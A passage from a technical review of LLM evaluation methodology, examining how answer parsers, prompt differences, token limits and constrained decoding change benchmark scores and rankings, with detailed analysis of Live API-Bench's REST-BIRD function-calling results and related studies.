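Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight. Berriche and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the old and new orders, which is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if it reverses. It was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, but the variation from resampling the questions did not explain the shifts there or on the other benchmarks.

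The new prompts and settings also changed the replies, so not all of this movement comes from parsing. To separate the two effects, Berriche and colleagues first compared old and new replies using a single regular expression. They then compared that expression with extraction by GPT-5.4 on the new replies. On AthenaBench, the first comparison gave a correlation of 0.34 and the second 0.99, so nearly all of the reordering came from the replies. Changes in the replies mattered more than extraction on five of the eight benchmarks, while extraction mattered more on SECURE and CyberMetric, and slightly more on MMLU-CS.

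#### What carries over to function calling

None of these benchmarks requires a function call. Berriche and colleagues think that failures involving token limits, stop sequences, extraction and denominators may also occur in other fields, but they did not test this.

The arithmetic of dropping replies is the same on any benchmark, and a newline stop or a short token limit would also cut off a function call that comes after reasoning. But the effects could differ in size. A stray letter in an error message can match a multiple-choice answer, while a complete call with the right arguments is very unlikely to appear by accident. A call also has brackets, quotation marks and argument types that a model can get wrong, unlike a single letter. The audit therefore shows which settings to check in a function-calling benchmark, but not how many points models are likely to lose because of them.

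### Comparing parsers with human readers

Two other studies measured what parsers miss by comparing them with people or with a judge that people had checked. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares regular expressions, language-model judges and a human annotator. The test covers three other models and 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, for a total of 1,200 human judgments. The prompts specified the answer format "the answer is X". The table gives the accuracy according to the regular expressions, then according to the human.

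| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84% / 89% | 79% / 85% | 80% / 80% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 56% / 66% | 59% / 73% | 59% / 59% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57% / 92% | 59% / 90% | 82% / 93% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% / 50% | 54% / 62% | 46% / 46% |

On MMLU, Gemma is one point ahead of Qwen with the regular expressions and five points behind with the human. *EuroLLM-22B* attributes this largely to Gemma's closer adherence to the requested format. Each of the other three benchmarks also has a reversal, such as on GPQA, where Gemma leads Llama by four points with the regular expressions and trails by four with the human. With 100 questions per benchmark, gaps of a few points are weak evidence about which model is better. The gaps are much larger on GSM8K, where Gemma leads Llama by 25 points with the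 regular expressions but by one point with the human.

In all twelve comparisons, the regular expressions gave a score equal to or lower than the human's. One would expect this if they mostly miss correct answers and rarely credit wrong ones, and the result supports treating their scores as lower bounds. The language-model judges' scores were within two points of the human's every time.

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, with 36 open models and 15 tasks. They prompted the models to end every reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A language model then labelled each reply as correct or incorrect, and its labels matched 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations.

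The rate of parsing failures varied widely by model and task. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, the parser failed on more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% from Qwen-3 32B. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a given passage, many medium-sized and large models had almost no failures. Larger models generally followed the format better, except for Llama-3 in mathematics, where parsing failures lowered the 8B model's score by 0.8 points and the 70B model's by 29.0.

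Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points because more than 60% of its replies were unparsed, so fewer than half of those replies were correct. Qwen-3 32B lost 2.6 points with about 20% unparsed, so roughly one in eight of those was correct. One reason could be the 2,048-token limit, which would leave some replies unfinished. Models can differ greatly in how many of their unparsed replies are correct, so an evaluator should not assume the same proportion for each when comparing them.

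A low parsing failure rate doesn't guarantee a fair score either. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points and fell about 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B rose six places though its score hardly changed. Parsing failures account for only 0.5 of the points Qwen lost. For the rest, the parser extracted an answer that didn't match the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues often trace such mismatches to answers that follow the format but contain extra words. The bounds would not reveal this problem, because these replies count as parsed. The nearest equivalent in function calling is BFCL's rejection of the correctly parsed "Miami, FL".

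Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose a small trained classifier as an alternative to a language-model judge that needs less compute. It reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, and takes about 200 milliseconds per reply on a laptop processor. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it agreed with the labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the regular expressions. They trained it on answers to questions, so an evaluator would have to test it on function calls before relying on it.

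### The case for dropping unparsed replies

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, defend dropping unparsed replies. They tested 53 models on 14 kinds of simple arithmetic and list tasks. Their parser looks first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then for code output, and finally for a number near the end. They report that the parser succeeded on 98.7% of 500 replies checked by hand.

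They sort the remaining 1.3% into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in thousands of tokens (31%) and endless repetition (22%). They argue that these are "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and conclude that accuracy should exclude such replies.

A model that repeats one character until it runs out of space has failed the item, so the premise is a reason to count the reply as a failure. Dropping it spares the model the penalty. Buried answers differ because a better parser might find them, but that is a reason to read those replies again rather than drop them. The breakdown is also hard to interpret. In a sample of 500, 1.3% is six or seven replies, which cannot be divided to give the percentages in the breakdown, so those percentages presumably come from a larger set.

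At a failure rate of 1.3%, the way unparsed replies are counted makes little difference to most results. A model with 75% accuracy over all items would rise to about 76% if unparsed replies were excluded. That could still change the order of close competitors, such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which Srivastava and colleagues place 0.35 points apart. One model's failure rate can also be much higher than the average across models. In the same study, instruction-following rates ranged from 47% to over 99%.

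Dropping unparsed replies is even riskier when the parser also checks whether an answer is plausible. For sorting tasks, the study's parser accepts only a list that contains the original numbers in the right order, so it accepts only correct answers. If the evaluator dropped everything the parser rejected, every wrongly sorted list would disappear from the score. The study's pseudocode avoids this by adding every reply to the total, whether or not the parser found an answer. But this counts unparsed replies as wrong, which contradicts the policy stated in the text.

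Dropping an item makes sense when the failure has nothing to do with the model's answer. Berriche and colleagues' software excludes an item if the judge fails to return a verdict, but counts an empty or unreadable reply from the tested model as wrong. Failed requests to the tested model should also be excluded. If SecEval's evaluator had excluded GPT-5.4's 2,189 error messages, it would have had no items left to score, and nobody could have mistaken the 0.3% that resulted from a rejected setting for the model's accuracy.

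## DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o on Live API-Bench

Parsing problems also appear in a benchmark that does require function calls. In 2025, Elder and colleagues at IBM Research turned questions about databases into the tool-calling tasks of Live API-Bench, which they published at the EACL conference in March 2026. Two of the best-known models they tested did surprisingly badly on the part called REST-BIRD. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 38% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, completed 31%. Watt-tool-8B, a small model specialised in tool calling, completed 43%.

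Elder and colleagues say DeepSeek-V3 scored low because it wrote chain-of-thought text (reasoning written out before the answer) that was hard to parse, and GPT-4o because it tended to answer the question instead of calling a function. The paper's tables, prompts and sample replies support only part of this explanation. The scores matter little today because newer models have superseded all those tested.

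### One function for each question

The questions come from BIRD-SQL, which pairs human-written questions about real databases with SQL queries that retrieve the answers. Elder and colleagues made three sets of tasks from eleven of the databases, on subjects such as California schools, Formula 1 and toxicology. In SLOT-BIRD, the model has seven general functions, such as filtering and sorting a table, that it has to chain together. SEL-BIRD splits these into many narrower functions. In REST-BIRD, a single function retrieves the answer.

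To build REST-BIRD, Elder and colleagues had a language model, Mistral-Large, write a small web service around each SQL query. They merged duplicate functions and ran the rest. A second language model compared the output with the original query's result, and they discarded any function that failed. The final set has 1,257 questions and 1,250 functions, and the model being tested chooses from an average of 125 functions per question.

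One question asks for the "highest eligible free rate" for students in Alameda County schools, which is the largest share of students who get free meals. The expected call is to a function whose name begins with `get_free_meal_count_ratio`, with `county_name` set to "Alameda". This function runs the original query, which sorts the schools by ratio and returns the top one. But its description is only "Get free meal count ratio for a given county", so a model could reasonably try to fetch all the ratios first and then find the highest. The model also has to avoid a very similar function that returns the ratio for a given type of school.

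A task is complete if the model's call returns the right data. The paper also reports intent scores, for choosing the right function, and slot scores, for filling in the arguments of correctly chosen functions. Each score consists of precision (the share of the model's choices that are right), recall (the share of the expected choices that the model made) and F1, which combines precision and recall.

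### Each model's prompt and parser

Elder and colleagues based the REST-BIRD prompts on BFCL's, but the prompts in their appendix differ considerably between models.

| Model | Form of the call | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Watt-tool | Function calls in brackets | No other text |
| Qwen2.5 | JSON object between tool-call tags | One or more calls allowed |
| Granite 3.1 | A marker, then a JSON list | Produce a single function call |
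| GPT-4o | JSON list | Produce a sequence of function calls |
| Mixtral | List of dictionaries | Produce a sequence of calls, with empty arguments |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The call, then a JSON list of the tools used | Return only the function's name, with empty arguments |
| Hammer | JSON list | No other text, and an empty list if no call is needed |

DeepSeek-V3 had the strangest instructions, which included returning empty arguments. If it had done so, it would have failed every question whose function needs an argument, and the expected calls have 1.38 arguments on average. It evidently did not follow this instruction most of the time, because its slot recall was 0.74, meaning it got about three quarters of the expected arguments right when it chose the right function. The prompt also leaves unclear what a correct reply looks like, because it specifies a tool call and then a list of the tools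 used.

GPT-4o's prompt specifies a sequence of calls, although every REST-BIRD question requires exactly one. Granite's prompt specifies a single call, which correctly hints that one is enough. GPT-4o's format instruction also begins with "If you decide to invoke any of the function", so the model could treat a reply without a call as acceptable.

The parsers differ too. For SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD, Elder and colleagues tried JSON first, then Python syntax, then tags, and they corrected common errors such as text before the JSON. For REST-BIRD, they mostly used regular expressions, two of which they print. The first, for DeepSeek's output, finds JSON in a labelled code fence. DeepSeek-V3's prompt doesn't mention a fence, so this pattern accommodates how the model wrote. The second, for Qwen and Hammer, finds text between tool-call tags. It matches Qwen's prompt, but Hammer's prompt asks for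 a JSON list without tags.

### What the scores show about unparsed replies

The table gives the REST-BIRD results for all ten models. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it, as explained below.

| Model | Intent precision | Intent recall | Parsed calls per question | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Watt-tool-8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 43% |
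| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 37% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 2.59 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 24% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 17% |

The paper's text states that Watt-tool-8B and Granite-3.1-8B both perform better than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. This is true of Watt-tool, but Granite beats GPT-4o only on intent recall. Granite's completion rate is higher than DeepSeek-V3's but four points lower than GPT-4o's.

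Elder and colleagues did not re-score the replies with a second parser, so nobody knows how many of the failures the parser caused. But precision and recall give a rough idea of how many replies went unparsed. Let N be the number of questions, M the number of calls the parser found, and K the number of those calls that name the right function. Each question has one right function, so recall is K / N and precision is K / M. Dividing recall by precision gives

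M / N = recall / precision,

the average number of parsed calls per question. This assumes that the scores pool all the questions, including those with unparsed replies.

For GPT-4o, the result is 0.66 calls per question, so the parser found no call in at least a third of its replies. The true share could be higher, because replies with several calls would offset replies with none. Of the calls the parser did find, 82% used the right function, the highest precision of the ten models. For DeepSeek-V3, the parser found no call in at least 23% of replies.

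The shares of unparsed replies are large enough to change the ranking. If 34% of GPT-4o's replies were unparsed, about a quarter of those would have to contain a correct call for it to match Qwen2.5-72B's 47%. If 23% of DeepSeek-V3's replies were unparsed, about 70% of those would have to contain a correct call. Assuming one call per parsed reply, GPT-4o completed about 58% of the tasks where its reply was parsed, and DeepSeek-V3 about 40%.

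A better parser could plausibly have put GPT-4o first, but only if GPT-4o's unparsed replies contained calls, and according to Elder and colleagues they tended not to. DeepSeek-V3's calls were supposedly hard to parse, yet to come first it would have needed a much higher success rate on its unparsed replies than on its parsed ones. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is less certain because at least one of its replies contains five calls. If the parser counted several calls in many replies, the share of replies with no parsed calls would be well above 23%.

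Hammer has the most extreme figures. The parser found no call in at least two thirds of its replies, although Hammer had the second-best intent precision and the best slot scores. This pattern would appear if the parser looked for tags that the prompt never requested, or if Hammer often returned the empty list its prompt allows. Someone would have to read Hammer's replies to find out which happened.

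Across the ten models, though, choosing the wrong function was probably a bigger problem than format. Elder and colleagues found that it was the most common error on REST-BIRD. Their method checks for format failures first, so a reply counts as a wrong choice only if the parser could read it.

### What the models actually wrote

Elder and colleagues print several of the replies they penalised, and these show what a more tolerant parser could have recovered. They chose the replies as illustrations, so the examples don't indicate how common each problem was.

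The expected answer to one toxicology question is a call to a function that returns the most common type of chemical bond. DeepSeek-V3's reply contains valid JSON, and Elder and colleagues concede that the function's name is arguably in the text, but they marked the reply wrong because it did not follow the prompt. A tolerant parser would have extracted the call, but the model would still have failed because the function it named was not the expected one.

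Another question is which molecules containing carbon are not carcinogenic. DeepSeek-V3 writes a four-step plan with a call in a code fence for each step. It then writes that it can begin with the first step and repeats that call in a fifth fence. Three of the calls contain placeholders such as "atom_id_from_molecule" for values that depend on earlier results.

A parser that takes the first or the last fenced block would get the same call, which looks up molecules containing carbon. A parser that takes every block would get five calls, three of them unusable. Judging by the function's name, the first call would return carcinogenic molecules as well as non-carcinogenic ones, so it probably wouldn't have completed the task. The reply is hard to parse, as Elder and colleagues say, but the model may not have lost a point because of the parser.

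GPT-4o's printed reply is to a question about which trading card and artist have the most ruling information, and whether the card is a promotional printing. GPT-4o lists three steps and ends with "Let's start by getting the ruling information for cards by artists." Elder and colleagues describe the model as trying to answer the question, but the reply is an unfinished plan, with no answer and no call for any parser to extract.

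Both models planned several steps for questions that a single function could answer. The prompts and function descriptions may have encouraged this. GPT-4o's prompt asked for a sequence of calls, and descriptions like the one for the free-meal function don't make clear that one call is enough.

Among the printed replies, Mixtral's is the most likely to contain a correct call that the parser missed. It opens with a complete call in valid JSON that looks up the status of a card named Cloudchaser Eagle. The model then invents another user question, writes a call for it, and repeats this until it reaches the length limit. A parser that stopped after the first list would have found the opening call. Mixtral's prompt labels the user's turn "USER", so the evaluator could also have set generation to stop when the model wrote that label. With either change, Mixtral would have received credit if its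 first call was correct.

Elder and colleagues also criticise the Qwen2.5 models for combining JSON with XML-style tags, which they say departs from the prompt. But Qwen's prompt specifies JSON between such tags. The printed reply does have some misplaced tags, which could cause parsing problems.

### GPT-4o in other set-ups

Elder and colleagues ran GPT-4o on SLOT-BIRD in prompt mode and native mode. Its intent F1 was 0.20 in prompt mode and 0.66 in native mode, but it completed only 3% of the tasks in each mode. The intent score in prompt mode therefore greatly understates how well GPT-4o can choose functions. The low score could be due to the prompt, the parser or both.

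The completion rate could stay the same because SLOT-BIRD tasks need 2.7 calls on average. Choosing the right functions isn't enough, because the model also has to pick the right database columns and pass each result to the next call. On SEL-BIRD, GPT-4o completed none of the tasks in native mode, compared with 9% in prompt mode.

GPT-4o has no native-mode result for comparison on REST-BIRD, the dataset where its score needs explaining. This is probably because OpenAI's interface limits function names to 64 characters, and the full name of the free-meal function has 78.

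In a second comparison, which does cover REST-BIRD, Elder and colleagues ran four of the models as ReAct agents. In each round, the model writes down a thought, names one function and its arguments on labelled lines, receives the result, and decides what to do next. It has up to ten rounds to finish the task.

| Model | Parsed calls per question, direct | Completion, direct | Completion, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
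| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 38% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.98 | 47% | 49% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.18 | 42% | 42% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.85 | 24% | 32% |

GPT-4o moves from third place to first. GPT-4o and Mixtral gain the most, and they also had the fewest parsed calls per question when called directly. With only four models this could be a coincidence, but we would expect this pattern if the direct set-up had penalised models for how they replied. A plan like the one GPT-4o wrote about the trading cards is a normal first step in an agent loop.

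The comparison cannot isolate the parser's effect because the loop also uses a different prompt and format, gives the model room to reason, and lets it correct a bad call after seeing the result. It does show that GPT-4o could complete more of these tasks than its 38% result suggests. There is no such evidence for DeepSeek-V3, which was not among the four agents.

Even in the loop, GPT-4o completed only half the tasks. When Elder and colleagues gave it only a tenth of the functions (6 to 15, depending on the database), it completed 71%. Choosing from the full list therefore lowered its completion rate by about 21 points, more than the 12-point difference between direct calling and the loop.

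The only other evidence on DeepSeek-V3 comes from a test where the models wrote SQL queries instead of function calls. On the REST-BIRD questions, DeepSeek-V3 got 29% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 27%. Writing SQL is a different skill, but the result makes it unlikely that Qwen's 16-point lead in function calling comes from understanding the questions better. The lead could still come from the prompts, the parsers, or a real difference in how well the models choose functions from a long list.

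*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from an overlapping IBM team, removes some of these differences by running every model in the same agent loop and passing the functions through a common tool interface. On tasks similar to REST-BIRD's, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 chose the right function 92.8% of the time, also had the right argument values in 81.8% of tasks, and gave a correct final answer in 70.4%. Most of its failures therefore came after it had chosen a function. The questions and scoring differ from REST-BIRD's, so the 70.4% can't be compared with GPT-4o's 50%.

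*VAKRA* also shows that a small model can match a much stronger one without an advantage from the parser. IBM's Granite-4h-small completed 50.0% of these tasks and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 49.5%. Claude had the right function and arguments in 76.3% of tasks, compared with 58.1% for Granite, but lost that lead when turning the results into an answer. Watt-tool's lead over GPT-4o on REST-BIRD therefore does not, by itself, indicate a parsing problem.

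### Should format failures count against the model?

Elder and colleagues consider correct formatting an essential part of tool calling, so they think it is reasonable to penalise models for format failures. They add that extracting calls from arbitrary text does not scale.

Safety is another reason to be strict. A parser that guesses which part of a reply is the call may run a call that the model wrote only as a draft. This would do no harm on REST-BIRD, because every function only reads data. In an application that can cancel orders or delete records, it would be better to reject an unclear reply than to risk running a discarded draft.

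Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) take the opposing view in *Measuring what Matters*. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers. Such formats can be difficult to produce, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format rather than a lack of the ability being tested. The researchers recommend testing formatting separately, allowing retries, and checking automated parsers for accuracy and bias.

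The disagreement is about what "tool calling" includes. Format belongs in the score if the term means producing something that a given program can run, but should be measured separately if it means choosing a function and its arguments. Elder and colleagues use the first meaning when they defend the penalty. But their introduction does not include following an output format among the challenges that the benchmark tests, which it lists as error handling, chained calls, generating parameters, interpreting results, and scale and diversity.

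The strict view is right for a developer who will use the evaluator's prompt and parser. It is also right for an evaluator who wants to know how well models follow a format, as long as the prompt states the format clearly and every model gets the same one.

The opposing view is right when the score is meant to show which model chooses functions best. Many developers will use native mode or write a parser for the one model they have chosen, so it matters little to them how well a model handles somebody else's notation. The argument about scale doesn't apply to them either, since they need only one parser. Elder and colleagues themselves wrote parsers for particular models, so they forgave some departures from the prompt and penalised others.

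Retries are another reason against a full penalty for format failures. If a second attempt works, the failure has added only one request, but a benchmark that scores only the first attempt gives the model the same zero as a complete failure.

Researchers need to check that their automatic evaluators score tasks correctly. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL. The experts disagreed with the automatic evaluator on 92 of them (18.5%). Parsers are only one part of an evaluator, so they may not account for all of these disagreements, but the rate is too high to assume that the model was wrong whenever a task is marked as failed.

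On REST-BIRD, the penalty is hard to justify even on the strict view, at least for comparing models, because their prompts differed in quality. No developer would deploy DeepSeek-V3 with instructions to leave the arguments empty, so its failures under that prompt are poor evidence of how it would perform in a real application.

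## Chain-of-thought text around and inside the call

DeepSeek-V3's hard-to-parse replies on Live API-Bench mixed reasoning with function calls. Many models do this, and whether it counts as a fault depends on where the reasoning comes from.

Some evaluators prompt the model to reason step by step, often with the words "think step by step". If the parser then rejects output because it contains reasoning, the evaluation penalizes the model for following the prompt. Models also add preambles that nobody requested, ranging from "Sure, here's the call" to a page of working. If the prompt forbids other text, such a preamble violates the instructions. Reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before replying, usually put their reasoning between a start marker and an end marker, so software that knows the markers can separate it from the reply.

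### How reasoning hides a call

The table shows five invented replies to the dice question, with the call in BFCL's bracketed form.

| Problem | Specimen | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the call | "This is a binomial problem. `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]`" | A parser that decodes the whole reply finds no call, because the first sentence is not code |
| Draft call | "`[calc_binomial_probability(n=5, k=20, p=0.6)]` swaps the counts, so `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]`" | A parser that takes the first match reports the draft |
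| Placeholder arguments | "The pattern is `[calc_binomial_probability(n=rolls, k=sixes, p=chance)]`, so `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]`" | A parser that takes the first match reports the pattern as a real call |
| Length limit | "Each roll is a six with probability 0.6. Over twenty rolls, the number of" | The reply ends before the call |
| Reasoning span | A start marker, "Twenty rolls, five sixes", then `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]`, with no end marker | A filter that deletes everything after the start marker deletes the call |

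Some models draft calls in their reasoning far more often than others. On 200 BFCL items, *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) let models reason for a fixed number of tokens before writing a call in JSON. In one version with 32 tokens of reasoning, 46% of Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning passages already contained part of a JSON call, compared with under 1% for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. A parser that searched the reasoning as well as the answer would therefore often find partial calls from the 7B model but rarely from the 1.5B model.

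BFCL's parser reads bare words as strings, so it accepts a placeholder such as `n=rolls`, and the checker then reports a wrong argument type. Taking the last call instead of the first avoids most drafts and patterns, but fails if the model ends with an example or an alternative.

A filter that removes reasoning before parsing can make two opposite errors. If it doesn't recognise the reasoning markers, it leaves the reasoning in and a strict parser rejects the reply. If the model writes the call before the end marker, or omits that marker, the filter may remove the call along with the reasoning. When a model server does the filtering, the call can be lost before the reply reaches the evaluator.

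### Correct calls that validators rejected

In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters, to call functions in response to Arabic requests. They then trained a further version to write a marked reasoning span before each call. Strict format validators classified many of this version's replies as parse failures because the reasoning came before the marker that opens a call.

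They also tested 240 samples with a check that required reasoning followed by the right call. Every reply had reasoning, 99.2% made a call, 99.2% named the right function, and the arguments were perfect. This means 238 replies named the right function, and the other two probably contained no call.

Nacar and colleagues don't report how many replies the strict validators rejected, so the size of the parser's effect is unknown. The results also don't show that reasoning made the model better, because the version without reasoning had less training and was tested on a much larger set of items. That version named the right function 62% to 76% of the time, depending on the dialect.

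Before fine-tuning, more than 87% of the model's replies failed to parse, which the paper calls structural collapse. That may be accurate for such a small model, but the paper does not break down what the failed replies contained.

### Long replies with nothing to recover

Verbose replies don't always contain a call. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) added irrelevant functions to BFCL items to create prompts of up to 120,000 tokens, with an average of 741 functions at that length. On simple items, Mistral-large's accuracy ranged from 94% down to zero, and GPT-4o's from 94% down to 76%.

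They print four of Mistral-large's replies to the longest prompts. One correctly works out the area of a triangle in prose, and another calculates 5 factorial as 5,760 instead of 120. A third looks for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15 by repeated subtraction, goes below minus 200, and breaks off in the middle of a number after 3,372 tokens. None of these contains a call, so a better parser would not have helped.

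The fourth reply copies out a function's definition, with the name slightly wrong, instead of calling the function. The definition has `name` and `parameters` fields, so a tolerant parser that accepts `parameters` as an alias for the arguments could wrongly parse it as a call.

In a second experiment, the models had to answer questions about long tool responses. One prompt asked for the shortest flight time in seconds and nothing else. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, instead began explaining how it would search the data. Because such replies were common, Kate and colleagues also report a looser score that gives credit if the expected answer appears anywhere in the reply. This score includes correct answers surrounded by prose, but it would also credit a model that mentioned the right number and then chose another.

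Output formatting can also distort a trend. Most models scored lower as the tool responses grew longer, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. It often wrote unrequested JSON objects when the tool responses were shorter, but not when they were longest. These objects may partly explain its low scores on the shorter responses.

### Asking for the call alone, or removing the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to write only the call. This makes parsing easier, but it can remove reasoning the model needs. In Qi's experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B made the correct call on 44% of items without reasoning and on 64% with 32 tokens of it. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.5% to 82.5%, and Phi-3-mini from 29.5% to 86%. An evaluator who forbids reasoning to make parsing easier is therefore measuring how well the model calls functions without reasoning.

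The instruction has less effect on a reasoning model that still reasons inside its marked span, because the instruction then restricts only the visible reply. Models can also ignore the instruction, as QwQ-32B did.

Of the four remedies discussed here, only removing the reasoning span works on stored replies, so the score still reflects what the model originally wrote. The safest filter removes text only when it finds both the opening and closing markers, and it keeps the full reply so that the removal can be checked.

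### Reasoning first and converting afterwards

Evaluators can also let the model reason freely and ask for the call in a second step. Qi did this by following the reasoning with a line that introduced the JSON call, so the parser had to read only what came after that line. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B as percentages of the 200 items.

| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
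|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

A little reasoning helped the model choose the right function, but with a lot of reasoning it chose worse than with none. Parsing errors explain almost none of this, because nearly every reply contained readable JSON.

The setup may exaggerate the harm from long reasoning. Both Qwen models used every token they were allowed, even if they had already chosen a function. Phi-3-mini stopped early on 68% of items at the 256-token limit and still got 66.5% right. Qi did not test models trained to reason at length, so the results don't show how long such models should reason.

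Some evaluators use a second model to convert the reply into a function call. The score then reflects both models, because the converter can introduce or correct mistakes. If the converter is given the question and the tool list, it may choose the function itself. It is safer to give it only the reply and tell it not to infer anything.

### Forcing valid output during generation

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation. A language model produces one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the required format to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

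Suppose the model, answering the dice question, gives a 70% probability to starting with a word such as "This" and 30% to starting with an opening bracket. If the format requires the bracket, the bracket's probability becomes 100%, and the model cannot write a preamble.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this cannot hurt under certain conditions. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes a complete answer Y, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each of its T steps. If the format permits Y, its probability under constrained decoding is

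P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Z is at most one, so this is at least P(Y). A correct answer that the format permits therefore never becomes less likely.

The proof assumes that the model has already done the same reasoning in both cases, so it doesn't cover a format that starts at the first token and leaves no room to reason. It also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the gain comes from replies that a more tolerant parser would have accepted.

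Nguyen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma2-9B to solve school mathematics problems and reply with a JSON object containing its reasoning and answer. It scored 0% without constraints, when only 0.2% of its replies could be parsed, and 86.7% with them. When it reasoned in prose and added a JSON answer at the end, it scored 82.9% without constraints. The 0% score evidently reflects the format check rather than the model's mathematical ability. Their examples of failures from prompts that ask for only a JSON object include one object in a code fence and another after a page of prose. They concede that both are extractable but count them as failures because neither matches the requested format.

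Constraints can also correct the answer itself. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It listed o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya". A constraint that required exactly four letters changed this to the correct "oyaa". The evaluator had supplied the answer's length, so the higher score no longer measured the model alone.

In function calling, limiting the name to the listed functions has a similar effect. When Qi did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B after 256 tokens of reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 25% to 58%. The result is relevant to an application that imposes the same limit, but it is not comparable with an unconstrained score. A model also can't abstain when the format requires a call, unless the format includes a way to make no call.

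With 32 tokens of reasoning, the same limit lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.5%. The model always had the right function, and all the failures were in the arguments. Qi attributes the drop to the software, which supplied the start of the call as fixed text instead of letting the model write it. But a model's next-token probabilities depend on the preceding tokens, whoever wrote them, so the fixed text must have differed from what the model would have written. This looks like a problem with the implementation, not with constraints in general.

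Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), a study of small models, reports that even optimized constrained decoding takes considerably more resources to generate each reply and lowers accuracy in some models.

### Do format restrictions harm reasoning?

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared prose answers with JSON and other formats on models that are now outdated. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks but often helped with classification. One cause of the lower reasoning scores was the order of the fields. On the task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

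Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main reason for the losses. This holds for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, where they report a 38-point gap and a parsing error rate of 0.15%. The conclusion is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, whose score on school mathematics fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt prescribed JSON fields. The paper reports a 60% parsing error rate for the model's JSON replies on that task, so parsing errors could account for nearly all of that loss.

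On 20 November 2024, .txt, a company that specialises in constrained decoding, published the rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. It used three parsers to re-score the same stored prose answers from Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task. A strict search pattern gave 35%, the language model that the original study used as a parser gave 57%, and a set of looser patterns gave 61%. The strict pattern had rejected answers such as "The final answer is: YOOI". The looser patterns had an advantage because Kurt wrote them after reading the rejected replies, but the prose baseline's score still depended heavily on the parser.

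Kurt also found that a prompt for JSON mode said "You must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. With a better prompt, JSON answers scored 73% without constraints and 77% with them. That difference is about six answers out of 150, and the company has a commercial interest in the result, so the gain is much weaker evidence than the criticism of the original prompt.

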